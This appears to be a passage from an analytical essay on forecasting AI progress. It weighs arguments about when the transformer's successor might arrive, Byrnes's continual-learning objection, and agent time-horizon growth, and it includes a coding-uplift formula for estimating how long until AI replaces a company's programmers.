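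The same formula also gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for the transformer's successor, which lends the sceptics some support. The result depends heavily on which invention one starts from. Counting reasoning models, which date from 2024, as the last big advance would cut the median wait to two years. The next big advance in AI might not be the one that AGI requires, and AGI might need more than one. If it needs two, and each independently has a 25% chance of arriving within three years, the chance of both arriving in that time is about 6%.

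Alexander's second argument, which doesn't rely on Lindy's Law, is that AI companies have little reason to risk a new approach while larger language models keep improving. If the improvement stopped, he expects a few months of confusion while companies tried the ideas they already had, then progress at about the old rate. Their computing power would let them scale up a new design much faster than they scaled up the transformer.

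This is plausible for a design that does well in small tests. A few months seems too short if several designs need full-size tests before anyone can tell which is best. FutureSearch's median forecasts put frontier models from the neolabs with other designs in the late 2030s, but those labs are small, and a company such as Google could move much faster once it decided to.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, has given a more specific reason to expect trouble, arguing that imitating people doesn't teach a model to learn continually as they do. A language model learns mainly by imitating text and stops learning when its developer releases it. It can use new information in its prompt, but Byrnes argues that this can't replace the lasting changes that occur in a person's brain over months of work. He doubts that further post-training can fix this problem.

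Byrnes expects the weakness to matter most when a job depends on many connected facts that aren't on the internet. An agent that has booked a user's travel ten times can keep a note that the user hates early flights. But someone who has spent a year designing a new machine knows how hundreds of decisions depend on one another, which is much harder to put into notes.

One reply to Byrnes is that language models no longer learn only by imitation. Reinforcement learning already changes them through experience, and developers could continue it after release. The obstacle might be mostly commercial, because every customer would need a separate copy of the model and would lose whatever that copy had learned when moving to a newer version. Byrnes could answer that occasional retraining is still very different from learning all the time.

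A fairly clean test would be to train a model on data that excludes general relativity, then give it one textbook on the subject and ask it to do a graduate student's research. Only a company that trains large models could run this test at full scale. Without it, it is hard to tell how soon the limit would matter. Byrnes has acknowledged that he has trouble turning his theory into predictions about particular tasks, and that he would probably have done badly if he had tried in 2021.

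### What should a forecaster change?

A forecaster first has to decide how much of the recent growth will continue. Suppose agents can now complete tasks that take a person a working week. If this time horizon doubles every three and a half months, it will reach 16 working weeks in 14 months. If the recent speed-up was mostly a one-off gain from the move to agents, and the doubling time returns to seven months, the horizon will reach only four working weeks in the same period.

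Programmers already have good harnesses, so they have probably made most of the gains available from moving beyond the chat window. But training on long tasks was still bringing large gains in late 2026. Most individual users had barely started to use agents, so use could grow quickly even if the models stopped improving.

Forecasters should also allow for sudden jumps. Errors compound over a long job, so a small gain in reliability per step can turn a tool that usually fails into one that usually works. Karpathy's change of habits in late 2025 looks like a response to this kind of jump.

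Other close observers were also surprised. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt reported that Claude Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2 were well above his expectations, and that Opus 4.6 then exceeded them again. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had also expected AI to speed up AI research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either. Repeated surprises are a reason for forecasters to widen their range, especially towards faster progress, as well as move their central estimate.

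It also helps to measure something closer to the effect one wants to predict. In its August update, the AI Futures Project gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up an AI company's software engineers. If u is the uplift now, u* the uplift at which a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI, and d the time in which u − 1 doubles, the wait is

d × log₂[(u* − 1) / (u − 1)].

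Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August and 20 at the milestone, with a doubling time of five months. This gives a wait of about 21 months, until roughly May 2028. If the uplift in August was 1.2, which the evidence also allows, the wait is 33 months. The formula makes it clear that people disagree about the current uplift, but it can't provide a good measurement of it.

Finally, slow progress in AI products is weak evidence of slow progress in the models. In 2024, someone who judged AI by ChatGPT would have missed how much longer models could work when a tester ran them in a loop. OpenAI and Anthropic now withhold some of their strongest models or limit who can use them, so public products may again understate what models can do. It is just as easy to overestimate models from benchmarks, since a model that finishes a week-long test may still fail at an afternoon's work in an office.
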